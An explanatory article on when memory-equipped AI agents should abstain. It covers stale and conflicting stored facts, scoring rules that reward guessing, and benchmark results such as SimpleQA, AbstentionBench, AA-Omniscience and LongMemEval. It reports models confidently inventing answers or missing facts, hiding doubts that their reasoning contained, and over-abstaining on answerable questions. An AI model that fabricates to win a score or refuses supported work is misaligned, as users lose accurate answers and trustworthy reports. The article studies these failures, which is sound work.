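# Abstention and calibrated "I don't know" answers in AI agents that rely on stored facts

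## What it means for an agent with a memory to say "I don't know"

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it take actions such as searching, filling in forms and placing orders. The model retains nothing between conversations, so developers give many agents a memory store, which is a set of records the agent saves outside the model and reads in later sessions. Those records can be missing, outdated or contradictory. When they do not support an answer, the agent should abstain, which means withholding the answer or action and telling the user so by declining, asking or deferring.

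Suppose an assistant saved a user's home address, 12 Mill Lane, two years ago when she ordered a lamp. Today she asks it to send a parcel "to my place". The assistant can read the saved address, but its memory contains no evidence from the last two years that she still lives there.

### How the address reaches the shipping label

*Agent Memory* (2026), a study of the computing workload behind such systems, splits the process into seven stages: ingestion, memory construction, storage, retrieval, prompt assembly, generation and maintenance. Ingestion takes in the conversation about the lamp. Construction turns it into a record ("home address: 12 Mill Lane"), and storage puts the record in a database. Two years later, retrieval looks for records relevant to the parcel, prompt assembly adds them to the model's input, and in generation the model writes its reply or fills in the label. Maintenance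 merges, corrects and deletes records in between. The write path consists of the steps that decide what the store saves, changes or retires. The read path consists of the steps that fetch records for a question, and the reader is the language model that answers from them.

The system may not check the address again in those two years. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) groups memory operations into formation, evolution and retrieval, and its model of an agent does not require all three to run at every step. A simple system may only split conversations into chunks and index them, in which case it would store a new address beside the old one. In more elaborate systems, a language model compares each incoming statement with the existing records and determines what to change.

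*StaleBench* (2026), a benchmark for outdated records in agent memory, includes a run of LangMem, LangChain's long-term memory library. LangMem uses a model to compare each new statement with similar stored memories and return memories to insert or patch. Over 329 statements, it made 327 inserts and 375 updates. It overwrote old values in place and added memories that no statement contained, such as a note that the user was probably interested in cycling. The library skipped another 61 patches because it could not apply them. An address record might therefore be the user's own words, a model's rewrite of them, or a model's guess. Telling which requires provenance, the link from a stored fact to its source.

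An error in memory can also lead to more errors. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes memory as a loop in which records shape the agent's decisions and those decisions shape the next records, so one bad write can pollute the store for many steps. If the assistant ships to Mill Lane and then saves "sent parcel to user's home, 12 Mill Lane", the two-year-old address now has a record with today's date.

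### Missing, stale and conflicting facts

A fact is missing when the question needs it and the store does not hold it. For example, the user may have typed her address into the lamp shop's website, and the assistant never received it. A failed search also leaves the model without the address in its prompt, even though the store holds it. In that case, the assistant should search again before asking the user.

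A stale fact was true when the agent saved it but no longer holds. The user moved in March, and somebody else now lives at Mill Lane. If she told the assistant about the move, the store should contain a newer authoritative record that supersedes the old one. Sometimes the only evidence of a change is indirect. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lives in Seattle and later talks about a new lease and utilities in Portland, without ever mentioning a move.

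Two or more stored records conflict when they support incompatible answers to the same question. Suppose the store has Mill Lane from the lamp order and 40 Harbour Street from a recent email signature. The later date does not resolve the conflict, since Harbour Street may be her office.

Stale facts are harder to notice than missing ones because retrieval succeeds and the record looks like any other. They can also do more harm. *TEPA* (2026), which proposes a mechanism for revoking outdated memories, compared several kinds of memory in a simulated environment whose hidden regime changed. After a full reversal, an agent with no memory scored 0.309, while one that kept every memory and one that overwrote old entries with new ones both scored 0.210. An agent with TEPA's revocation scored 0.950. A full reversal is an extreme case, since most users do not change everything about their lives at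 once.

Whether an agent can use an old record depends on the question as well as the record. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) sorts records into active, superseded, retracted and expired. Its running example is a Saturday hike that a user plans and then cancels. An agent that retrieves the plan but misses the cancellation can answer as if the hike were still on. The agent therefore has to check whether the store holds anything relevant and whether it holds a record that would make the answer wrong. Deleting old addresses would prevent the agent from giving Mill Lane, an old address, in answer to "where should this go?", but it would also remove the fact needed to answer "where did I live when I bought the lamp?"

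Keeping only the newest record does not always solve the problem either. In one of Mullick and Tüzün's retrieval tests, a rule that kept the newest record for each attribute handled none of the 26 retraction cases, because a cancellation may not be the newest record for the attribute it cancels.

An agent can only act on these distinctions if the system records them when it stores a fact. If a cancellation is never recorded, for example, the agent can't abstain because of it. The systems that Mullick and Tüzün examined recorded such changes badly. Their own earlier system, FR-Bank, marked 5,968 of 18,936 entries as stale, where the reference had about 102. Yet it kept an obsolete assertion active after 72% of the events that should have superseded one. In Mem0, a widely used memory library, updates overwrote the old value, and for 12.7% of entries the only sign of a change in the search results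 was an update time. Mem0 also offers a history for each memory, which the test did not consult. The users were synthetic and the counts came from automatic matching with no human check, so I would not rely on the exact figures, but the overall failure to record changes properly is clear enough.

### What a good response looks like

Abstention includes more than saying "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty, partial answers and outright refusals. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts any response that refrains from answering directly, including one that adds caveats or answers only part of the question.

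In the parcel example, the best way to abstain depends on what information is missing. If the agent has no stored address, it should ask the user for one. Declining outright would be honest but would leave her to work out what the agent needs. If she is asleep and the job runs overnight, the agent can prepare everything except the label and defer the rest.

With only the two-year-old record, the agent can see how old the record is but can't tell whether the address is stale. It can check a source, such as a recent delivery confirmation, or ask, "I have 12 Mill Lane from two years ago. Is that still right?" If the user had only asked what address the agent had for her, attaching the date would have been enough, because "two years ago you lived at 12 Mill Lane" stays true wherever she lives now. A courier can't use that answer, and many other responses that work in conversation also fail when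 the agent has to act, because the action needs a single value.

When the stored addresses Mill Lane and Harbour Street conflict, the agent can help by giving a conditional answer: Mill Lane if the parcel is for her home, Harbour Street if it is for the office. She can then choose with a brief reply. But if the store holds a clear record of her move, the agent should use the new address. Asking again would be over-abstention, which means withholding an answer or action that the available evidence supports.

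### Ignorance in the weights, and refusal on safety grounds

A language model also holds facts in its weights, the numbers that training sets. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) formally describes stored memory as affecting the output through what the agent retrieves at answer time, while the weights stay unchanged. The two sources fail independently, so the agent should still name the capital of Australia even though that fact is probably not in the user's memory store. Switching to a larger model would not supply the user's new address, which is not in the weights.

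"Stale" has a second meaning when it refers to knowledge in a model's weights. AbstentionBench uses it for questions about events after a model's training, where the answer the model learned may have expired. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on questions that call for abstention and found that model size made almost no difference, while extra training for step-by-step reasoning cut abstention by 24% on average. The models were from the GPT-4o and o1 generation, so these numbers are old. They are also weak evidence about memory stores, because a model could reliably decline questions about last week's news and still copy a two-year-old address from its prompt onto a shipping label.

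Refusals on safety grounds should also be kept separate from "I don't know" answers. An agent that won't ship a parcel because it contains something illegal may have every fact it needs. Wen and colleagues group such refusals with lack of knowledge and propose three scores: whether the question is answerable, how confident the model is in its response, and whether the question and response fit human values. If any score is zero, the system abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues leave refusals based on policy, safety or copyright out of their test. That seems the better choice for studying memory, because a count of abstentions that included these refusals could rise even if the agent noticed no gaps in its records.

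Wen and colleagues' scheme could also miss the problem with the old address. The request is clear and harmless, and the reader has good reason to be confident about what the record contains. All three scores could therefore be high, and the parcel would go to Mill Lane, unless the designer builds the age of the evidence into one of them.

### Coverage, selective accuracy and calibration

Suppose a system faces 100 questions. It answers 60 and gets 54 of those right. Coverage is the share of questions that it answers, here 60%. Selective accuracy is the share of answered questions that it answers correctly, here 54 out of 60, or 90%. Neither number reveals whether the 40 silences were justified. For that, someone has to label which questions the evidence could support, for example like this:

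| | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports an answer | 54 | 4 | 12 | 70 |
| Evidence does not support an answer | – | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| All questions | 54 | 6 | 40 | 100 |

The system withheld 40 answers, 28 of them correctly. The other 12 were to answerable questions. Wen and colleagues' survey defines the over-abstention rate as the share of answerable questions that a system declines to answer, which here is 12 out of 70, or about 17%.

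A system with high selective accuracy can still be nearly useless if it abstains too often. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), an experiment on obsolete facts, describes a preliminary run whose prompt encouraged the answer UNKNOWN. On 74 questions about facts that had changed, the model received only the current statement. It gave 28 right answers, no wrong ones and 46 UNKNOWNs, so its selective accuracy was 100% and its coverage 38%. The paper does not count this run as main evidence because so much abstention makes it unclear whether the model would have picked the stale value.

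*Ground Truth First* (2026) compared memory systems over long use. Of the most accurate system's errors, 93.9% were specific wrong answers and few were abstentions. For the least accurate system, 62.7% of errors were specific wrong answers. The most accurate system still invented the fewest answers in total, so a user would be right to prefer it, but it rarely gave any warning when it failed.

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If the system states 90% confidence in each of its 60 answers and 54 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If it had stated 99%, it would have been overconfident. Calibration alone does not identify which answers to withhold. A system that would get 66 of the 100 questions right and states 66% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no basis for choosing which questions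 to answer.

When an agent relies on stored facts, its confidence may refer to what the record contains rather than to what is still true. An agent may be right to be 99% sure that the record contains 12 Mill Lane, while the chance that the user still lives there is far lower. The agent should use only the second probability to decide where to send a parcel.

### Where the idea comes from

The option to withhold an answer is much older than language models. Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters, treated recognition as a statistical decision problem and assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between error and rejection rates. In outline, the machine names the most probable class only when its probability is high enough,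 and otherwise rejects the case. The weights given to errors and rejections set the threshold. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes the rule as background and notes that researchers commonly generalise its principle under the name "selective prediction".

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the subject the name "selective classification" and studied what trade-offs are achievable. Their selective classifier is a pair: a function f that predicts, and a function g that accepts a case (g = 1) or rejects it (g = 0), with values in between for a random choice. Coverage is the average of g over all cases, E[g(X)]. Risk is the average loss on the accepted cases:

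R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

Here X is the case, Y is the true answer and ℓ is the loss. If the loss is 1 for every error and 0 for every right answer, selective accuracy is 1 − R.

If the correct rule belongs to a known finite set, a classifier can avoid all errors by answering only where every rule consistent with the training data agrees. The share of cases it rejects shrinks as the data grow. This guarantee of coverage does not hold in general for infinite sets of rules. Even when the rules are simple linear classifiers, some data distributions force a learner to reject every case to guarantee zero errors.

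These results assume that the correct rule stays fixed, which is no longer true when a user moves house. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, distinguishes two reasons to reject a case: ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right relationship between input and answer, and novelty, where the input is too unlike the training data. Conflicting records resemble ambiguity, and a missing record loosely resembles novelty. An outdated address resembles neither, because the request is ordinary and the store contains one clear answer.

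One response is to apply the reject option to the retrieved record, before the agent answers. In *Learning When to Remember* (2026), a controller for coding agents decides whether a retrieved record enters the prompt. The paper's reason is that a wrong record in the prompt biases later reasoning without anyone seeing it, while people can see a wrong answer and roll it back.

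## Scoring rules and the choice between guessing and abstaining

Chow's rule weighs errors and rejections separately, but most tests of language models give zero for both a wrong answer and an "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring is a main reason models still state false facts with confidence.

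### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

The first part of Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn, so it can't work out a stranger's birthday it has never seen. The paper compares producing valid statements with sorting valid statements from invalid ones. It proves that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on the sorting task, less some correction terms that are usually small. For facts with no pattern, the rate of false output is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

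A finished product can avoid false answers despite this bound. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that would never make anything up, because it has a database of answers and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. An agent that answers only from its memory store is close to that program, except that its stored facts can go out of date.

The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday. Any date it gives has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" always earns zero. The same reasoning applies to any question, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one answer has some chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading. If two models have the same information and only one abstains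 when uncertain, the one that always guesses will score higher. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they will tend to pick the version that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards in mid-2025, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an honest "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing made-up facts could score 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but a model can get a calibration error of zero by answering every question wrongly and stating 0% confidence each time.

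The incentive to guess follows from simple arithmetic. A survey of benchmarks cannot prove that this incentive is what makes today's models guess, but the inference is plausible, and it also applies to agents with memory. According to the paper, a search tool does not change the incentive, because a guess still scores better than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing useful. The same is true when an agent is asked for the user's address and its memory store does not contain it.

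### Two small models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's web page about the paper, compares two small models on SimpleQA. The last two rows of the table below can be calculated from the first three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
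| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Selective accuracy | 46% | 24% |

o4-mini's accuracy was two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When gpt-5-thinking-mini gave an answer, it was right nearly half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for o4-mini.

The newer model's lower accuracy does not mean that it knew less. In the journal version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reran both models with the scoring rule stated in each question, and the GPT-5 model was then the more accurate. It had evidently abstained earlier on some questions that it would have got right.

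OpenAI designed SimpleQA to measure more than accuracy. *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible while giving as few wrong answers as possible. People who report results often quote only the number of correct answers.

### How sure is sure enough

The usual remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model whose answer has a chance p of being right expects

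p − (1 − p) · L

from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than L / (1 + L). Call that threshold t. Rearranged, the penalty that produces a given threshold is L = t / (1 − t), and the expected score from answering becomes (p − t) / (1 − t). Answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75, and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) If a model is 60% sure of its answer and the penalty is 3, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Under right-or-wrong grading, the same answer has an expected score of +0.6.

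A small penalty for wrong answers reverses the SimpleQA ranking. If each wrong answer loses L points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75L per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L, so the newer model leads once L exceeds about 0.04. With a penalty of 1, the scores are −51 and −4, both lower than the zero a program would score by declining every question.

Exams for people have long used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues mention India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates can read the marking rule in the instructions and decide when to guess.

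### An address that gets older

The threshold sets how sure the agent must be before it ships the parcel. The agent still has to estimate how sure it is, and for a stored fact that estimate depends on how old the fact is. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

Suppose that users' addresses change at a constant rate of 0.15 a year, which gives each user about a 1 in 7 chance of moving within twelve months. The chance that an address saved T years ago still holds is then e^(−0.15T). Suppose also that the reader gives the right address 95% of the time when the record is current, and never when it is stale. The chance that its answer is right is

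p(T) = 0.95 · e^(−0.15T)

With a penalty of 3, the agent needs p(T) to be above 0.75. The two are equal at T = ln(0.95 / 0.75) / 0.15, or about 1.6 years. The record of 12 Mill Lane is two years old, so p is about 0.70 and shipping without a question has an expected score of about −0.2. The agent should ask. The point at which it should start asking depends heavily on both the penalty and the rate of change:

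| Threshold (penalty) | 0.05 moves a year | 0.15 moves a year | 0.30 moves a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (1) | 12.8 years | 4.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 0.75 (3) | 4.7 years | 1.6 years | 0.8 years |
| 0.9 (9) | 1.1 years | 0.4 years | 0.2 years |

With a threshold above 0.95, the agent should never ship from memory alone, however fresh the record, because the reader itself isn't reliable enough.

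In practice, the designer has to estimate the rate at which users move. The cut-off is inversely proportional to that rate, so if the estimate is half the true rate, the agent will trust addresses for twice as long as it should. Even an accurate average can give the wrong cut-off for individual users. Suppose half the users move at a rate of 0.05 a year and the other half at 0.25. The average is 0.15, but the right cut-offs at a penalty of 3 are 4.7 years and 0.9 years. An agent that uses 1.6 years for everyone will ask the settled users to confirm their addresses three years too early, and will keep shipping to the mobile users' stored addresses until its chance of being right has dropped to 64%.

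The rate may also vary over time. If λ(s) is the rate at age s, the exponent becomes the accumulated rate:

p(T) = 0.95 · exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(s) ds)

If a student's twelve-month lease began when the agent saved her address, she almost certainly still lives there after ten months but may well have moved after thirteen. The constant-rate formula gives probabilities of 84% and 81%, so the agent would ship in both cases. The lease's end date would be far more useful than the record's age. Other evidence can also override age, such as a delivery she confirmed last week at an old address, or a message about hiring movers soon after she gave a new one.

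The agent should still answer only when p exceeds t. But p can be badly wrong, and following the rule can then lead the agent to answer when it should abstain, or abstain when it should answer.

### AbstentionBench

Some newer benchmarks count abstentions separately from errors. To build AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues started with a shortlist of 82 datasets, kept 16 general ones in which at least some questions call for abstention, and added four sets of maths and science problems. For three of those four, they took ordinary exam problems and deleted everything before the final question, which removed the facts needed to answer it. AbstentionBench has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds: unknown answers, false premises, stale knowledge, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent. Missing context is the most like a gap in an agent's stored facts. In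 one example, someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog and provides the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

The benchmark's main score is abstention recall, which measures how often a model abstains when it should. The benchmark also reports precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, which falls when the model abstains on questions it should answer. A small language model decides whether each response counts as an abstention, and its decisions matched human labels on 88% of a sample. That is accurate enough to detect large differences between models, but small differences could be noise.

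The 24% average fall in abstention after reasoning training comes from a fairly well-controlled comparison. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, a DeepSeek R1 variant and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Both reasoning models abstained less, even on the maths and science problems that reasoning training is meant to help with. When s1.1 was allowed more tokens (pieces of words) for reasoning, from 512 up to 4,096, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall did not improve and sometimes fell. The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out, and sometimes the model invented the missing facts.

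This looks like the effect that Kalai and colleagues would predict, and another of the experiments tests it more directly. Tülu 3 is an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention got worse after the last stage, which uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program can verify as correct. On questions with missing context, it began to get worse earlier, when the model learned from example responses. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that those examples contained few such questions. So right-or-wrong rewards appear to be one cause among several, at least in this family of models.

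Reasoning does not always make models less likely to abstain, though. On SimpleQA, OpenAI found that the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left more questions unattempted than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o did. SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, while many AbstentionBench questions test whether a model detects that necessary information is missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models do detect internally that such a problem has no solution, but don't state this in their answers. If that holds generally, models could tell users more about whether a question is answerable than their final answers do.

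Two smaller results are useful for building an agent with a memory. More accurate models tended to abstain less on questions whose answers had changed since training, so accuracy is a poor guide to how a model will handle outdated knowledge. A system prompt that listed the situations calling for abstention raised recall without much loss of precision. Such a prompt is easy to try, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it improves the model's grasp of uncertainty.

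### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tests models from many developers on 6,000 questions covering 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score runs from −100 to 100. Wrong answers lose as much as right answers gain, and abstentions count as zero, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

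The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that only four of 40 models scored above zero, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 13. The other 36 would have done at least as well by declining every question. By spring 2026 the top score was 33. GPT-5.5 was then the most accurate model, at 57% according to Artificial Analysis, but came third on the main score with 20. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, it answered wrongly more often than its rivals and abstained less often. Subtracting its score of 20 from its 57% accuracy gives a wrong-answer rate of about 37%.

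The current version, from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones and most models score lower on it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. The page also gives a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

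These figures are enough to work out roughly what two of the leading models did, and how they would rank under other penalties:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Withheld or partial | about 37% | about 10% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with penalty 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with penalty 3 | about 45 | about 2 |

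Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice when wrong answers carry no penalty, and Gemini 4 Carbon is far better when the penalty for a wrong answer is three times the credit for a right one. For the parcel, that would favour Gemini 4 Carbon. But this comparison only rescores existing answers, and either model might answer differently if the prompt stated the penalty. The questions also test facts in the models' weights, so the ranking may not carry over to outdated records in a memory store.

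A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of 0%. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is impressive, but the model is outside the top three on the main score, so it can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Claude Fable 5.1 gave a right answer to one more question in every hundred instead of abstaining, its wrong answers would stay at 22 while the denominator fell from 32 to 31, raising its hallucination rate from 69% to 71%.

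Kalai and colleagues asked for the main scoreboards to change because they expected separate hallucination tests to have little influence. At least one general scoreboard has moved in that direction. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' overall model ranking gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and a modest 5% to avoiding hallucinations, which a pure accuracy score would not count at all.

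### Can one penalty fit every use?

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. Overstating the lift's limit is also worse than understating it. A benchmark with a single hidden penalty would favour whichever models happened to suit that penalty.

They propose writing the scoring rule into the question, which they call an open rubric, and testing each model under several rules. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when they do. They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025. The table gives each model's average score per question with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, first without the rule in the prompt and then with it.

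| | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models did better once they were told the scoring rule, and they abstained more as the penalty rose, but still far too little. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero even though the prompt stated the threshold. So stating the rule helps, but it can't correct a model's overestimate of how likely it is to be right.

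Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. This is less of a problem for agents, because the developer can set one for each kind of action. The developer could require the assistant to be 50% confident in an address to mention it in conversation and 75% confident to print it on a label. A wrong choice of threshold for labels will still affect every parcel.

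### Do penalties make models too cautious?

A model trained or selected under penalties may also decline questions that it could have answered. In the same experiment, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Without a stated rule, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's right answers from 71% to 61%, and the reported scores imply that its wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. This lowers the model's score on an accuracy leaderboard but raises it when the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.5.

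In principle, the scoring rule penalizes too much caution. A model that is 95% sure and abstains under a penalty of 3 loses an expected 0.8 points. This only works if the model can tell when it is 95% sure. For a model that scores below zero, the easiest way to improve is to stop answering, and a single total would not show this. A benchmark therefore also has to report coverage and over-abstention.

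The rule also assumes that abstaining has no downside, which is usually untrue for an agent. If asking the user carries a penalty of a, the agent should answer when p exceeds (L − a) / (1 + L). With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for interrupting her, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65. The agent could then use the two-year-old Mill Lane address, at about 0.70, without asking. Whether it should ask depends on how much she would mind the question as well as how much she would mind a lost parcel.

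Kalai and colleagues admit that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too simple, and call it a "false trichotomy". The three categories don't cover responses that hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question back. If the agent answers "You lived at 12 Mill Lane two years ago" and the user has since moved, a grader using these categories could mark the answer right because it matches the record, wrong because the user lives elsewhere, or "I don't know" because it doesn't say where the user lives now.

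## Missing facts: the abstention questions in LongMemEval

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test facts in a model's weights. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests facts that a user mentioned to a chat assistant in earlier conversations. Each of its 500 questions has its own history of dated chat sessions, which the assistant reads in order before it gets the question. In the standard setting, a history has roughly 50 sessions and about 115,000 tokens. A longer setting has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens. The questions test five abilities: recalling a detail, combining details from several sessions, keeping up with changed facts, reasoning about time, and abstaining when the user never mentioned the information.

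### Making an unanswerable question

Wu and colleagues started with 164 user attributes, such as pets, commuting and job promotions. A language model wrote background stories about these attributes and proposed questions. The researchers kept about 5% of the questions, most of which they rewrote. They then listed the facts that each answer depends on and had a model act out chats in which the user mentions these facts in passing. For example, a user who has just bought a car might ask for help with car insurance. Annotators checked the chats, edited about 70% of them, and mixed them all with unrelated ones.

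To test abstention, Wu and colleagues changed 30 questions so that each has a false premise. The change can be small, as an example shows in the per-question results published by Vectorize, the company behind a memory system called Hindsight. The ordinary question asks how many engineers the user led on starting as Senior Software Engineer, and how many the user leads now. The right answer is four, then five. The abstention version asks how many engineers the user leads after just starting as Software Engineer Manager, a job the user never mentioned. In the published run, Hindsight replied that the user leads five engineers as Senior Software Engineer. It had substituted the job in its records without pointing out the mismatch, and the judge marked the reply wrong.

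Hindsight did better on "What did I bake for my uncle's birthday party?", another question in Vectorize's results. The user had only mentioned baking for a niece's party. Hindsight replied that it had no record of the user baking for an uncle, and added that the user had made a lemon blueberry cake for the niece. This is a good way to abstain, because a user who mixed up the relatives still gets the answer.

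In both cases the history has a record that fits the question in all but one detail. That makes these questions harder than ones about a subject that never came up.

The labels depend on what the user said, whether or not the system stored it. When Wu and colleagues tested the commercial assistant Coze, it often failed to record facts that users mentioned indirectly. If an assistant has lost a fact this way, "I don't know" is the honest answer, but it scores zero on LongMemEval, the same as an invented answer. The abstention questions cover only facts the user never supplied, and the benchmark grades all other questions as right or wrong, which rewards guessing.

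### How the judge grades an abstention

A language model, originally GPT-4o, judges each response as right or wrong. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) prints the instructions used in its evaluation for abstention questions. The judge receives the question, an explanation of why it has no answer, and the response, and decides whether the response correctly identifies the question as unanswerable. A response can do this by saying that the information is incomplete, or that the history contains something related but not what the user asked for. The reply about the niece's cake meets this standard, and the reply about the five engineers doesn't.

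Wu and colleagues compared the GPT-4o judge with human experts on 30 abstention answers from each of two models. The judge agreed with the experts on 29 of GPT-4o's answers and 27 of those from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Three disagreements could shift a separate score for 30 abstention questions by 10 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for a score over 500 questions.

### Six points out of a hundred

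Thirty of LongMemEval's 500 questions test abstention, so a system that never abstains loses at most 6 percentage points of overall accuracy. If a developer changes the prompt so that the model always answers, the system can lose up to 30 abstention questions, but it gains every answerable question that it used to decline and now gets right. If it gains more than 30 of the 470 answerable questions, or about 6.4%, its overall score rises even though it no longer abstains when a fact is missing.

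Overall accuracy therefore reveals very little about abstention. Hindsight's best reported score is 91.4%, or 457 right answers and 43 wrong ones. A system could get the same score while failing all 30 abstention questions. Hindsight probably didn't, since it handled the uncle question well, but its published table doesn't rule that out. Latimer and colleagues list abstention among the abilities they evaluate, but the table covers six other question types and has no row for abstention. Vectorize's results classify the uncle question as a single-session question, so a correct abstention there raises the score for recalling details.

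LongMemEval's early results for commercial products don't cover abstention. Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Coze in August 2024 with 97 questions from a version of the dataset that had no abstention questions yet.

### Separate scores for abstention

*Drawing on Memory* (Stern and Nadel, 2026) does report abstention separately. It compares ways of storing facts in Letta, a framework for agents with memory, using a 100-question version of LongMemEval with 20 abstention questions. Stern and Nadel's method saves each fact with a short imagined scene, such as a race bib pinned to a corkboard beside a church bulletin. The scene is labeled as not being evidence. A control agent saved only the facts. Both agents had instructions to say they don't have the information if a search finds nothing.

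| | Answerable questions right | Abstention questions right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letta with no instructions for saving facts | 0 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 20.0% |
| Facts only | 35 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 53.5% |
| Facts and scenes | 54 of 80 | 19 of 19 | 73.7% |

(A processing fault removed one abstention question from the last run, and Stern and Nadel compare the last two agents on the 99 questions they share.)

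The first agent had stored nothing it could retrieve, so its perfect abstention score was worthless. For the other two, it would help to know how many of the missed answerable questions each agent declined and how many it answered wrongly, because a user would much rather hear an unnecessary "I don't know" than a made-up fact. The control agent missed 45 answerable questions.

Imagined scenes could give an agent more material for false answers. There is no sign of this in the scores, but there are too few questions to tell much either way. Even if an agent gets 19 out of 19, its true failure rate could be as high as about 15% at the 95% confidence level. With a perfect score on all 30 of the original abstention questions, it could still be as high as about 10%. Those figures also assume that the questions resemble what real users ask.

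### A prompt against refusals

Developers who compete on overall accuracy have a reason to discourage "I don't know". In *Memanto*, Abtahi, Rahnema and colleagues (2026) describe raising their memory system's LongMemEval score from 56.6% to 89.8% in five stages. At the third stage, they replaced their answering and judging prompts with versions adapted from Hindsight's code. They describe the new prompts as a remedy for two faults in the evaluation: models refused to answer ambiguous questions, and judges rejected correct answers worded differently from the reference answer.

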